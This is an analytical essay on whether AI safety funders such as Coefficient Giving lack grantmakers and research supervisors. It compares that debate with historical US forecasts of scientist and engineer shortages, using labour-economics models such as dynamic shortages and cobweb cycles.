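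The $30m is also higher than the average. Coefficient's job advert said each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10m a year. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant teams, so spending $1bn in 2026 would average about $23m each.

Another reason Muehlhauser wanted more staff was that Coefficient had moved towards creating new organisations itself, in addition to answering applications and renewing earlier grants. Its staff look for important work that nobody is doing, find someone able to lead it and help that person get started. As examples, Muehlhauser mentioned a scorecard for AI companies and better tools for monitoring the written reasoning of AI models. Coefficient had closed one call for proposals to free staff for this work.

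Creating an organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant. Suppose a renewal takes 40 hours and moves $5m, while finding a founder and planning a new project takes 400 hours and moves $2m in the first year. The renewal moves 25 times as much money per hour. But if the new organisation can use $20m a year by its fourth year, renewing its grant will move four times as much money as the $5m renewal, for perhaps the same 40 hours. The early effort is worthwhile only if enough of the new organisations grow.

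Berger believes they do. He wrote that for many of Coefficient's best grants, its staff first had to recruit a founder, and that the finished projects then far exceeded the standard for funding. He gave MATS as an example of what an early grant can achieve. It was a side project of some students when it received $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS shows that a small first grant can lead to something large, but the students had the idea themselves, so it is little evidence of whether a funder can do well by thinking of a project and then looking for a founder.

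### Known organisations that could use the money

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes judged grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, did not see why money should go unspent. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could make good use of another $10m. In the comments under Muehlhauser's post, he said the fund employs people for a month or two, without requiring years of experience in AI safety, to distribute millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient could use the same method if it works, and that the fund should stop using it if it does more harm than good.

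Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It might want to depend less on Coefficient, while other donors' money was scarcer.
- It might do some good with the money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and Coefficient could not recheck every grantee every few months.
- It might be waiting for Coefficient's staff to look at a renewal.

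He added that Alexander might have missed some large grants that Coefficient had just approved. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year.

Only the last two reasons in the list describe a shortage of grantmakers. Hiring more people at Coefficient would not give an organisation the other donors it wants. If a project falls below Coefficient's standard, Coefficient is choosing to save the money for something better. Muehlhauser did not say how common each reason was, so it is unclear from his reply how much a few quick renewals could have achieved.

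He was clearer about the new staff's work, which on his team would probably be mostly planning and creating new projects. He thought this needed much more time and knowledge than judging applications. So Alexander had a good answer to the claim that money must go unspent without new hires, but a weaker one to the claim that new hires could find better uses for it.

Alexander also complained that organisations beg for staff and then reject thousands of clever people. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, had earlier told him that the shortage was of relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Muehlhauser partly disagreed. He agreed that some posts needed experience, but named four colleagues who had joined his team during or soon after university and directed large sums within 18 months. Coefficient could hire only so many people like them before it needed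 more managers. A reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

In June another commenter posted what appeared to be a rejection email from the same hiring round, which said that Coefficient had received over 1,500 applications. Nobody has confirmed that the email is genuine, but if it is, the claim of too few applications needs explaining. Many people may have applied after Coefficient extended the deadline, or Coefficient may have meant that it had too few strong applicants. According to the email, the applicants who did well had already been involved in AI safety or a related field and could propose good projects. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* likewise warns that it is hard to get hired without both knowledge of AI safety and professional experience, and that there is no well-developed route into the job.

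One reader asked why Coefficient did not make an offer to the runner-up. Muehlhauser said it sometimes did, but would not hire anyone below its standard, partly because managers' time was scarce. Others found this hard to accept when the alternative was leaving millions of dollars unspent, and one of them told him to hire more managers. Job seekers have had the same dispute with AI safety research groups, but grantmakers have a weaker excuse, because the largest funder in the field can afford another manager and a research group may not be able to.

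### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch, who chooses grants through Manifund, tried to test Muehlhauser's claim. He extended McAleese's headcount to about 1,400 people by May 2026 and assumed 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would look after about three organisations. He expected a talented person to manage more than that, especially since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grant. Many grants are also renewals for well-known organisations, which should take less time.

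A grantmaker at Coefficient, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the comparison was not very informative. Grantmakers spend much of their time on people who are not yet in the field, so the better comparison would be with everyone who could work in it with funding. Grantmakers also help grantees plan and hire. The grantmaker mentioned a colleague who had worked closely with Heron AI Security on a list of the most urgent security problems.

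Abramovitch was not convinced. He wrote that if the field had one grantmaker for every worker, everybody would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. He added that if Coefficient had more trouble finding good projects than funding them, that could be a reason for its grantmakers to start projects instead of recruiting more grantmakers.

The figure of 50 was a guess. Manifund's November bulletin lists about 140 full-time equivalents at the funders in the table, including operations and communications staff. Using that number lowers the ratio to ten workers per funder employee, which makes Abramovitch's puzzle harder to explain. Doubling the number of workers, as some critics of McAleese's count would, brings the ratio back to 20. Neither ratio shows how much one more grantmaker would add.

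Aaron Scher, another commenter, thought the dispute depended on whether funders are any good at creating organisations. He thought Coefficient had plenty of money but few strong applicants. If a funder in that position has staff who can reliably create good projects, he argued, it should hire more of them. If its staff can't, additional grantmakers will have little to do and would be more useful working directly on AI safety. In Scher's experience, building a field is very hard, and he had seen no evidence that would make him confident in Coefficient's approach. He added that almost every organisation thinks it needs more staff.

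Muehlhauser had written that the approach was going well and that Coefficient had found several founders outside its usual circles. Coefficient has not published how many projects it tried to start, how many failed or how much staff time they took. Without those numbers, Scher's objection remains unanswered. Muehlhauser may be right, but someone deciding whether to become a grantmaker cannot check the most important part of his argument.

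### Investigating less

One commenter, Buhl, suggested that Coefficient was short of grantmakers because it investigated each grant so thoroughly, and that it could lower that standard instead of hiring. Buhl, who had worked a little on helping people start organisations, also doubted that creating projects for others was an efficient use of talent, because it is hard to pass on a vision or to find a good founder who isn't already busy with something as valuable.

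Whether faster checks are worth the extra mistakes depends on how much harm a bad grant does. Suppose a grantmaker has 1,000 hours. At 100 hours per grant, they can fund ten projects, and nine turn out well. At 50 hours per grant, they can fund 20, and 16 turn out well. If the other four only waste money, and the funder has plenty, the faster method is clearly better. It is worse if each bad grant does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. Some grants could do that much harm, for example by speeding up dangerous research or damaging the field's reputation with a government. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought that Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looked like a terrible decision in hindsight.

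Faster checks also don't help a funder that has only ten projects to consider. And legal and administrative work remains however quickly a grantmaker decides. Another commenter noted that this work grows with the number of grants, not with their size, and is heavier for grants to individuals or recipients abroad.

Hazell replied to Buhl in late June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

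### Faster decisions, larger grants and outside help

In September 2026, Coefficient said it had shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay. A typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10m for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking with him. He was setting up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety.

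It had also made much larger grants, and most of its grants above $20m for catastrophic risks dated from 2026. These included $160m for Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems behave as intended. That grant was as much as five of Muehlhauser's new grantmakers would move at $30m each. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, was to receive more than $70m over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, $68m over three. Redwood and Epoch are well known and have long records, much like the organisations on Alexander's list.

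Coefficient's AI giving was on course to triple in a year, but its staff grew much more slowly. It planned to hire about 70 people in 2026 and had 217 across all its causes in the autumn, so even if it had made every hire and lost nobody, it would have grown by only about half. Alexander and Buhl were therefore right that Coefficient could spend much more without many more grantmakers. It is too early to know whether the larger, quicker grants were as good as the earlier ones. In September, Coefficient still said that staff time was its main constraint.

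It had also handed its programme for people changing careers, along with money to support it, to the course provider BlueDot Impact on 4 September. BlueDot now takes five days on average to award grants of up to $20,000, and 12 to award career-change grants of up to $200,000. By 1 November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15m in total, or about $7,000 each. Coefficient's grant to Resolution was 17 times that total. Grants this small take a lot of a funder's time relative to the money they distribute, but they are often what a newcomer needs.

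Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders that opened on 9 September, offers them from $200,000 to more than $200m. Coefficient also recruited talent scouts and offered a reward to anyone who refers a successful founder. It was paying outsiders to do some of the searching that Muehlhauser had wanted new grantmakers to do. If the scouts find good founders, Coefficient will need fewer staff to look for them, but it will still need people to judge the founders' plans.

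Pooled funding rounds also used outsiders to judge projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to distribute between $14m and $28m in its main round of 2026. With 12 part-time judges and a second funder, Coefficient's main donor Moskovitz, it recommended $63m for 115 grants. Moskovitz thus paid for a version of the method that Alexander had recommended. The head of the company that runs the round admitted to confusion, delays and complaints from judges, and some applications that the judges had recommended received nothing through the fund.

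Lightcone Commons, a new pool with a similar method, had 15 part-time evaluators by November, including Alexander. It expected to distribute about $45m in its first round, roughly twice its original forecast, and hoped to hold a round every month. It normally adds a 2 per cent fee for the evaluators, which would be $900,000 on $45m, or $60,000 each. Large donors pay a lower rate, so the evaluators probably received less. Even so, some people who already have other jobs will evidently do part-time grantmaking for pay. Lightcone Commons had not published its grants by 1 November, so outsiders could not yet compare them with those made by full-time staff.

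A smaller experiment, Grantmaking.ai at Manifund, suggests that money was still short for small projects. It had $1m to give and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and it funded 33 at about $30,000 each. At least 58 projects had a reviewer's endorsement but no grant, so they lacked money rather than someone to evaluate them. Some may not have been worth funding, since one reviewer's endorsement is a lower standard than Coefficient's.

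### No open roles in October

Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles on 15 October 2026. Five months earlier, Coefficient had too few grantmakers to spend its money, so the lack of openings might suggest that the shortage had ended.

An employer's vacancies don't measure how many more people it could use. Coefficient Giving, for example, fills many of its posts in rounds. An earlier round, which included AI grantmaking posts, closed on 23 November 2025, and the next large one came the following spring. Between rounds, managers have to train the people they have just hired, and they may advertise nothing even if they could use ten more good grantmakers. Anyone interested could still send Coefficient a general expression of interest, and the careers page directed possible founders to Project Tailwind.

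The closed round doesn't prove that the shortage continued either. Coefficient may have found the people it wanted in the spring, or its faster procedures may have reduced the number it needed. Its statement in September that it lacked staff is the best evidence that the shortage continued, but the statement comes from the employer, and the page was empty only a month later.

Other funders were not hiring many grantmakers. On 1 November, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis had no open roles, while the OpenAI Foundation had 15, including two on its AI resilience team. Outsiders could judge the shortage better if Coefficient published how many positions it meant to fill in the spring, how many it filled, how many candidates declined offers, and how long good proposals now wait to be read.

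## Predicted shortages of scientists and engineers in the United States

The argument over shortages of AI safety staff is only about ten years old, and it is too early to check some of its predictions. American officials and employers have warned of shortages of scientists and engineers since the 1950s, so the outcomes of many of those warnings are now known. Economists who studied them also explained how a shortage of skilled people can last for years in a market where pay is free to rise, and then turn into a surplus.

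The warnings intensified after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957 and many Americans feared that their country was losing its technological lead. Freeman and Salzman (2018) recount in *Introduction to "U.S. Engineering in a Global Economy"* that economists were unsure what a "shortage" of scientists and engineers could mean. If engineers are scarce, their pay should rise until enough people want the work. Readers later raised the same objection about AI safety.

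### The pay test

Blank and Stigler (1957), in *Demand and Supply*, turned this reasoning into a test. They argued that a shortage exists in a free market when the number of workers grows more slowly than the number employers want to hire at recent salaries. Employers then bid against each other, and engineers' pay rises relative to other people's. Blank and Stigler set aside claims that the country had too few engineers for some national goal, such as having 10 per cent more than a hostile power, because nobody agreed on what the goal should be.

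Between 1929 and the early 1950s, engineers' pay fell by about a third relative to the average earnings of all employees and by 40 per cent relative to doctors' incomes. Their relative pay recovered a little after the Korean War began in 1950 and the government spent more on military research. But starting salaries for engineering graduates rose by 39 per cent between 1950 and 1955, about as much as those for accounting graduates (40 per cent) and somewhat more than the earnings of manufacturing workers (32 per cent). Blank and Stigler concluded that there had been no shortage up to at least 1955.

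The test only works if employers compete on pay and engineers are willing to move, and Blank and Stigler checked both. The largest private employer employed only about 2 per cent of the country's engineers, too few to hold salaries down on its own. A quarter of the engineers who stayed in civilian work between 1939 and 1946 had changed industry at least once.

Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, economists working with the research organisation RAND, objected that people had only started complaining of a shortage after the Korean War, so the last few years mattered and not the whole period since 1929. Later data supported them. With just two more years of figures than Blank and Stigler had, the economist W. Lee Hansen had already seen signs of a shortage in 1958. Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, concluded that Blank and Stigler "simply published too soon". He found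 that engineers' pay had been rising relative to that of the average employee since about the time of the war, though he could not say the same of their pay relative to other professions.

The pay test had produced opposite results within about a year. It can confirm a shortage once several years of salary data are available, but a student choosing a degree in 1955 could not have waited for that data.

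### How posts stay empty while pay rises

Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, used the term "dynamic shortage" for a shortage that lasts because pay is always catching up with demand. When demand for engineers rises, employers cannot fill all their posts at the current salary, so they gradually raise their offers. The higher pay attracts more people and leads some employers to manage with fewer engineers, so some of the vacancies disappear. If demand then stayed the same, a few more pay rises would eliminate the rest. But if demand keeps growing, the salary needed to fill every post keeps rising too, and actual salaries stay below it.

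Suppose that employers want 1,000 more engineers every year, and that each $1,000 rise in pay removes 500 vacancies, partly by attracting engineers and partly by reducing the number employers want. Each year, employers raise pay by $1 for every vacancy. In the first year there are 1,000 vacancies, so pay rises by $1,000 and 500 vacancies remain. The next year, growth in demand brings vacancies to 1,500, pay rises by $1,500, and 750 remain. Eventually there are 2,000 vacancies at the start of each year. Pay then rises by $2,000 a year, which removes 1,000 vacancies, the same number that growth in demand adds. Once demand stops growing, the number of vacancies halves every year.

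If employers respond half as strongly, raising pay by 50 cents a year for each empty post, the shortage grows to 4,000 vacancies, but pay still ends up rising by $2,000 a year. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, proved this for many linked markets, such as those for different kinds of engineer. For a single market, let e be the yearly growth in demand, m the number of vacancies that a one-dollar pay rise closes, and k the yearly pay rise, in dollars, for each empty post. Vacancies settle at e/(km), and pay rises by e/m a year, regardless of k.

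So how fast pay is rising can show how fast demand is outgrowing supply, but not how many posts are vacant. It can also mislead early on, since with the slower employers pay rises by only $500 in the first year, although 1,000 posts are vacant and the number is about to grow. Blank and Stigler could therefore have been right that pay had risen only a little, and the employers could also have been right that they couldn't find engineers.

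Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, in *How to Define Labour Shortage*, report that Arrow and Capron blamed the shortages of the 1950s mainly on very fast growth in demand and said that slow adjustment made them last longer. How quickly pay adjusts depends partly on how many people have long-term contracts. Kellogg Insight's *When You're Stuck on "Help Wanted"* describes newer research on why firms hesitate to raise pay. They would have to match the raise for existing staff, and they may also fear that pay will be hard to lower later or not know that candidates have better offers elsewhere.

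### Freeman's cobweb

In the 1970s the economist Richard Freeman accounted for the time that students need to qualify. In his model, students choose a subject based on what its graduates earn today. If engineers are scarce and well paid, many students enrol in engineering, and about four years later they all look for jobs at once. Pay falls, fewer students enrol, and after another four years engineers are scarce again. Economists call this a cobweb because of the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* describes the same steps for young people planning careers.

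In a hypothetical profession, each class has 1,000 graduates, who start on $80,000. Employers suddenly want 500 more graduates at any given salary. Each $1,000 rise in starting pay persuades employers to hire ten fewer graduates and attracts eight more students to the next class. At about $108,000, employers would hire 1,222 graduates, and that many students would want to enrol. But nobody can know that salary in advance, and students decide whether to enrol by looking only at what the previous class is earning.

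| Class | Starting pay when they chose | Graduates | Compared with 1,222 | Starting pay they received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $80,000 | 1,000 | 222 too few | $130,000 |
| Second | $130,000 | 1,400 | 178 too many | $90,000 |
| Third | $90,000 | 1,080 | 142 too few | $122,000 |
| Fourth | $122,000 | 1,336 | 114 too many | $96,400 |

The second class enrolled during a real shortage and got $40,000 less than they expected. The third class enrolled at a bad time but did well. The swings get smaller because students in this example respond to pay a little less strongly than employers do. If students responded more strongly than employers, the swings would grow.

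Engineers became the standard example of a cobweb market. Freeman studied the American market for engineers from 1948 to 1972 in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers* (1976). Syverson repeated the analysis and extended it to 1986 in *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), and reported that the model followed enrolment accurately over the whole period. Research spending and engineers' starting pay relative to other graduates' earnings were both important influences on enrolment.

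That result doesn't prove that students ignore the future, because today's salary is also a reasonable clue to later ones. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen tested several assumptions about what students expect and, according to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, found that students do seem to look ahead, and that fewer enrol when engineering schools already have many students who will graduate before them. If so, supply should swing less than in Freeman's model. In the example above, if students foresaw everything, the second class would have 1,222 students earning about $108,000, and there would be no surplus.

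The market for petroleum engineers shows how a shortage can still lead to a surplus. American oil companies hired few of them for decades. In the early 2000s, older engineers began retiring just as oil prices and exploration rose, and starting salaries jumped. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, found that the number of graduates quadrupled between 2003 and 2013, and that almost all the extra graduates were American students. By 2015 the number was five times what it had been in 2005–06, according to Freeman and Salzman. Two leading departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, had foreseen the risk of a surplus and tried to limit their numbers, but other universities admitted the students instead. The country ended up with more graduates than the industry was hiring, and then the oil price fell. Students may generally consider future demand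 when choosing a degree, but these students could hardly have predicted the oil price four years ahead.

### The shortfall of 675,000

The most notorious prediction came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds much of American university research. In 1989 Peter House, its chief policy analyst, wrote a 34-page paper that the agency never formally published. House told Mervis, in *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models*, that his team started from the fact that the number of college-age Americans was shrinking. If the same share of them studied science and engineering, fewer people would graduate in these subjects than in the mid-1980s. The missing bachelor's degrees would add up to 675,000 by 2006, or about 34,000 a year.

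This forecast estimated only how many people would graduate, not how many scientists employers would want to hire, but the agency's leaders presented it as a shortage. It also assumed that young people would not respond if scientists became scarce and better paid, although Freeman's work had shown that engineering students did. Teitelbaum recalls in *No Shortage of Shortages* that the leaders of a few top research universities joined the NSF in warning of a "looming shortfall".

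The shortage never came. In a paper published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), Eric Weinstein writes that unemployment among new PhDs in technical fields rose sharply. The NSF's projection was about bachelor's degrees, but a country that badly lacked scientists would surely have employed the most highly trained ones. *Pundits Foresee Stiffer Job Competition In Academia*, another article by Mervis, reports that analysts had come to worry more about the quality of future scientists than about their number. In 1992 a House subcommittee held a hearing on how the NSF had produced and used the projection, and the agency's head eventually apologised for its part in the alarm.

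Such forecasts can also be too low. In 1949 the Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that the United States would have 450,000 engineers by 1960. Blank and Stigler found that, by the same method of counting, the country already had 475,000 in 1950. The bureau had missed many people who became engineers without an engineering degree, and it had assumed that the share of engineers in the workforce would keep growing at about the slow rate of the 1930s.

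The people predicting a shortage may also benefit from the prediction. Weinstein came to see the NSF and the groups representing universities as advocates for employers, who gain when there are more scientists to choose from. His criticism is part of a campaign against American immigration policy, so he has a side in the dispute too. But the general worry is well founded. Köllő and colleagues cite a study of Russian firms, which found that firms complaining of a labour shortage were less efficient than average, paid less and did not raise wages in response.

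### Too few engineers and too many physicists

A national total can also hide shortages in some fields and surpluses in others. Folk found persistent shortages of aeronautical and electrical engineers after the Korean War, when chemical, civil, mining and industrial engineers were in fairly good supply. In 2012 the president's science advisers called for about a million more graduates in science and technology over ten years than the country was on course to produce. Three years later companies lacked data scientists and software developers, while there were more graduates in chemistry and physics than jobs for them. Lists of scarce specialists still included petroleum engineers, although universities were already producing too many.

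Even a single occupation may be too broad a category for identifying a shortage. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak point out in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (2013) that American statistics put all computer programmers in one group, but employers look for people who know a particular programming language.

People can sometimes move from a crowded speciality to one with vacancies. In the 1990s, physicists who could not find work in physics took jobs in finance. According to Freeman and Salzman, about a third of the 70,000 to 75,000 Americans who graduate in engineering each year take other jobs because they find them more attractive. A better offer might draw some of these roughly 24,000 people a year into engineering, so the number of graduates is a poor guide to how many people an employer could hire.

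Some employers are also less able than others to adjust pay. In the 1950s and 1960s, school systems paid all teachers on the same scale, so they could not offer more to mathematicians when industry did. Folk reports that people without the right training ended up teaching a substantial part of high school mathematics. Universities and the federal government had similar trouble.

### What applies to a field that depends on donors

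AI safety nonprofits resemble those schools more than they resemble engineering firms. The largest private employer of engineers employed 2 per cent of them, but Coefficient Giving expected to supply over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026. If it and a few other funders decide what a reasonable salary is, pay at nonprofits may stay flat no matter how many posts are empty. It may also jump because one funder changes its policy, even if the number of qualified people stays the same. Relative pay is therefore weak evidence about shortages at nonprofits, though it is more useful for AI companies, which compete with each other for staff.

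Barnow and colleagues found a similar exception in American health care. The government decides how much it reimburses for the home care of many elderly and poor patients, and they had found in earlier work that the rules often made it hard to recruit and keep care workers.

Many technical beginners in AI safety can retrain in months through the fellowships that have multiplied since 2024. A cobweb cycle with a lag of a few months should be milder than one with a lag of four years, because students have less time to crowd in before pay or job prospects change. The lag in engineering also shortened after 1990, when the United States expanded its visas for skilled temporary workers. Employers could then bring in engineers within about a year, according to a National Academies report, so cycles became faster and changed wages less. Software engineers who move from technology companies could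 have the same effect in AI safety.

This helps only with posts that such people can fill. Researchers need years of experience before they can supervise others, so the supply of supervisors is more like that of scientists with doctorates. The National Academies noted that lags are much longer in that market, where a change in demand may not appear in statistics until years later. The field's shortage of supervisors and abundance of beginners resembles the job market when companies wanted data scientists but there were too many physicists.

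Demand for AI safety workers may be even less steady than demand for engineers was. Engineering jobs depended heavily on military and research budgets, and petroleum engineering jobs on the price of oil. AI safety jobs at nonprofits depend on the wealth of a few donors, which can halve within a year, as it did in 2022. Suppose that in the cobweb example demand falls back to its original level just as the second class graduates. Employers would hire 1,000 of the 1,400 graduates at the old salary of $80,000, and all of them only if pay fell to $40,000. If nonprofits held salaries at $80,000, 400 graduates would be left without jobs in the field.

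A single training programme also cannot prevent a surplus by admitting fewer people. Each AI safety fellowship decides how many people to admit, and applicants rejected by one can go to another, as students did when the two Texas departments limited admissions.

When people say that the world needs many more AI safety researchers, they often mean that the danger calls for them. This is a shortage relative to a goal, one of the kinds that Blank and Stigler distinguish. The claim may be true, but a trainee cannot infer from it that anyone will have the money to employ them. The NSF's readers made a similar mistake when they took a fall in the number of graduates to mean that jobs would be waiting.

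## How to tell whether a shortage will last

The American shortage of petroleum engineers took about ten years to become a surplus, while the funding surplus that Todd described in 2021 lasted little more than a year. The table compares the American warnings with the four cases from the existential risk field.

| Case | Reported shortage | Evidence at the time | What changed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
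| Effective altruist organisations, 2015–2020 | People for direct work | Todd's forecast, then surveys of managers | More people applied, and employers began to want specialists and managers | About three years for junior posts; senior people were still scarce in 2020 |
| Funding surplus, 2021–2022 | People who could put $46bn to use | Todd's estimate of donors' wealth | Share prices fell and FTX failed | 12 to 16 months |
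| AI safety research, 2024–2026 | Research leaders, then supervisors | Two rounds of interviews, mostly with employers | Nothing so far | More than two years and continuing |
| Grantmaking, 2026 | People to find and judge projects | Unfilled places at Coefficient Giving | Quicker checks, larger grants and part-time judges eased it | About four months to ease; Coefficient still reported it in September |
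| American scientists and engineers since the 1950s | Engineers, later science graduates in general | Employers' complaints, salaries, a projection of student numbers | More students enrolled, and demand sometimes fell | About ten years for petroleum engineers; the shortfall forecast in 1989 never came |

In all five cases, demand could change faster than people could train. A donor's fortune or the price of oil can halve within a year, but an engineering degree takes four years. The jobs that needed the least preparation also filled first. By 2018, effective altruist employers had plenty of junior applicants but still lacked senior staff, and safety research later had the same imbalance.

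The cases differ most in their evidence. For American engineers, economists could check decades of salary records after the debate had died down. The evidence for the field's own cases is mainly what employers and funders wrote about themselves. The 2021 surplus is also the only case in which funding accounted for almost all of the change, while the number of capable people hardly changed.

### Earlier forecasts

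Comparing the field's past hiring forecasts with what happened would be very useful. MATS has not formally done this for the forecasts that yams and colleagues published in 2024. John Teichman, who wrote the later report for MATS Research, suggested checking back in two years. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek recommends that people in the field publish forecasts of how hiring needs will change.

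A few older forecasts give a rough idea of how well shortages can be predicted. In 2015, Todd predicted that people would become scarcer relative to money for a few years, and he was about right. In 2017, 80,000 Hours warned that money could run short within five years. It did for many organisations in 2022, but mainly because of the collapse of a donor who had not yet been giving on a large scale in 2017.

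These cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and people remember the dramatic failures best. Still, Todd had good reasons in both 2015 and 2021 for his view of what was scarce at the time. His mistake in 2021 was about how long the shortage would last.

### Can supply catch up?

New supply ends a shortage only if the number of suitable people grows faster than the demand for them. Coefficient Giving can approve a grant in 12 days, but a researcher needs years to become a supervisor. If employers want 1.5 times as many supervisors as there are, and each year supply grows by a fraction s and demand by a fraction d, the shortage ends after ln 1.5 / ln((1 + s)/(1 + d)) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

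If every supervisor trains one successor in three years, supply grows by 26 per cent a year. The shortage then ends in about three years if demand grows by 10 per cent a year, in about ten if demand grows by 21 per cent (McAleese's estimate for technical staff), and never if demand grows by 30 per cent. Nobody knows either growth rate well enough to tell which of these will happen, so any forecast that gives a precise end date is unreliable.

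A team that grows quickly from a small base may still have added few people. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient, wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that his team had tripled in a year. By then it had three people investigating grants, so it had probably added only two.

People already in training will enter the job market even if demand falls before they finish, as the petroleum engineers did. It therefore helps to know how many there are, when they will finish and which jobs they will be able to do. At least 2,000 research fellows are expected to finish in 2026, for example, but few of them will be ready to supervise a team or run an office.

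Whether a shortage will last also depends on why employers reject applicants. If most of those rejected lack the skills, more training could end the shortage. But if employers turn away people who could do the job, there are too few posts or supervisors, and more training will increase the number of qualified people waiting for a post.

The number of applicants can't show whether a shortage will last. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, based on 25 interviews in 2026, reports 670 applications for a single special projects post. Reading them at five minutes each would take 56 hours, and one interviewee described a recruiter spending 30 seconds on a CV. Employers with many applicants have reported anything from five or fewer suitable people to 20 or more. The number of applicants who met the standard is the useful figure, but employers rarely publish it.

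*Industrializing a small field* (2026) repeats Boyd Kane's claim that fellowships reject over 95 per cent of qualified applicants because they lack mentors. That figure looks too high. If a fellowship accepts 3 per cent of applicants, the figure can be right only if at least 60 per cent of applicants are qualified. It is also hard to reconcile with the fact that many fellowships leave places empty.

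### Can the money disappear?

A talent shortage lasts only while somebody can pay for the missing people. One way to measure the risk of losing that funding is to calculate how many equal-sized donors would produce the same concentration of funding. This number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of the total. It is about three for the 13 funders in Manifund's estimates for 2026.

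Even three is too high, because the calculation treats the funders as independent. Moskovitz pays for most of Coefficient's grants and also gave to two of the other funds. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth and the pledges from Anthropic's founders and staff both depend on what investors will pay for AI companies, so they could shrink together, as Moskovitz's and Bankman-Fried's fortunes did in 2022.

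In 2025, Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200m across all its causes. This makes funding less vulnerable to a fall in one donor's wealth, but it does little for applicants whom Coefficient's staff reject.

A large pledge is weak evidence that money will arrive. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, announced that it was giving $20m a year to AI safety. According to Manifund, the money does not seem to have arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website. Signed grants covering several years are better evidence, because grantees can rely on them to hire people.

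### Do employers act as if people were scarce?

An employer that loses a lot from an empty post should be willing to raise pay, accept a slightly weaker candidate or redesign the job. If it does none of these, it may be losing less from the vacancy than it claims.

In late 2025, Coefficient wanted to hire three or four technical grantmakers but was not confident of finding them. Mendel expected to lower the hiring bar slightly but feared that lowering it a lot would do diffuse, long-term harm. He admitted that Coefficient might have struck the wrong balance. Such a small change suggests that suitable candidates were scarce, but that Coefficient thought a poor hire would do more harm than a vacancy.

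Unfilled posts can also result from slow hiring. Suppose an employer takes eight months to fill a post and each person stays for three years. The post is then empty for 8 months in every 44, or 18 per cent of the time, even if a qualified person answers every advert. If hiring takes two months, the figure is 5 per cent. In the 2026 interviews, professionals trying to enter the field described employers who explicitly preferred an empty post to the risk of a wrong hire. A commenter who had worked in regulated financial services thought most firms there accepted occasional bad hires as normal and considered late hiring the bigger risk.

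Changes in funding bars are harder for outsiders to detect. Coefficient Giving explains in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) that it gave about $13m to 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers, after planning to give about $5m. The extra spending does not necessarily mean that the bar fell, since Coefficient credited the number and quality of the 474 applications. An outsider would have to compare similar projects from different years to find out whether the bar had moved.

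The people who report shortages often gain from being believed. Muehlhauser argued for more grantmakers in a post inviting people to apply to Coefficient, and MATS Research ended its report on talent needs with an appeal for donations. They may still be right, since an employer with a real shortage would also advertise. But a survey of 30 employers won't remove the bias, because averaging their answers cancels out individual mistakes but not the effect of an interest they share. Żurek warned that her own review relied heavily on a few prolific sources, especially Coefficient's grantmakers, Kidd and MATS. Several articles about a shortage may therefore reflect the experience of only one or two organisations.

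An organisation's spending on hiring is better evidence of a lasting shortage than its statements are. In the summer of 2026, Coefficient Giving (2026) was advertising for several recruiters and offering $5,000 for any referral that led to a hire. The reward is small compared with a salary, but an organisation that expected to stop hiring would be unlikely to take on recruiters.

### Research supervisors

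The shortage of research supervisors looks likely to last the longest of the three, because demand is growing and the most likely new supervisors have had little time to learn. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Kidd, puts the number of former MATS fellows at about 446. By autumn 2026, those who took part in winter 2023–24 had worked for less than three years since the program.

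Mentoring within MATS has grown much faster. MATS (2024) reports 20 mentors for 63 fellows that winter, and MATS (2026) reports about 100 for about 120 in a typical recent cohort, so the number of fellows per mentor fell from about three to just over one. If mentoring a fellow for three months were the same job as managing an employee, the shortage would be nearly over. Employers still report it, so they probably lack people who will take responsibility for a team for years, or positions for them.

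Employers will probably still report this shortage at the end of 2028. The probability seems to be about 75%, and most of the uncertainty is about funding. A large fall in AI share prices could stop organisations from hiring, which would end the shortage within a year or two even if no new supervisors became available.

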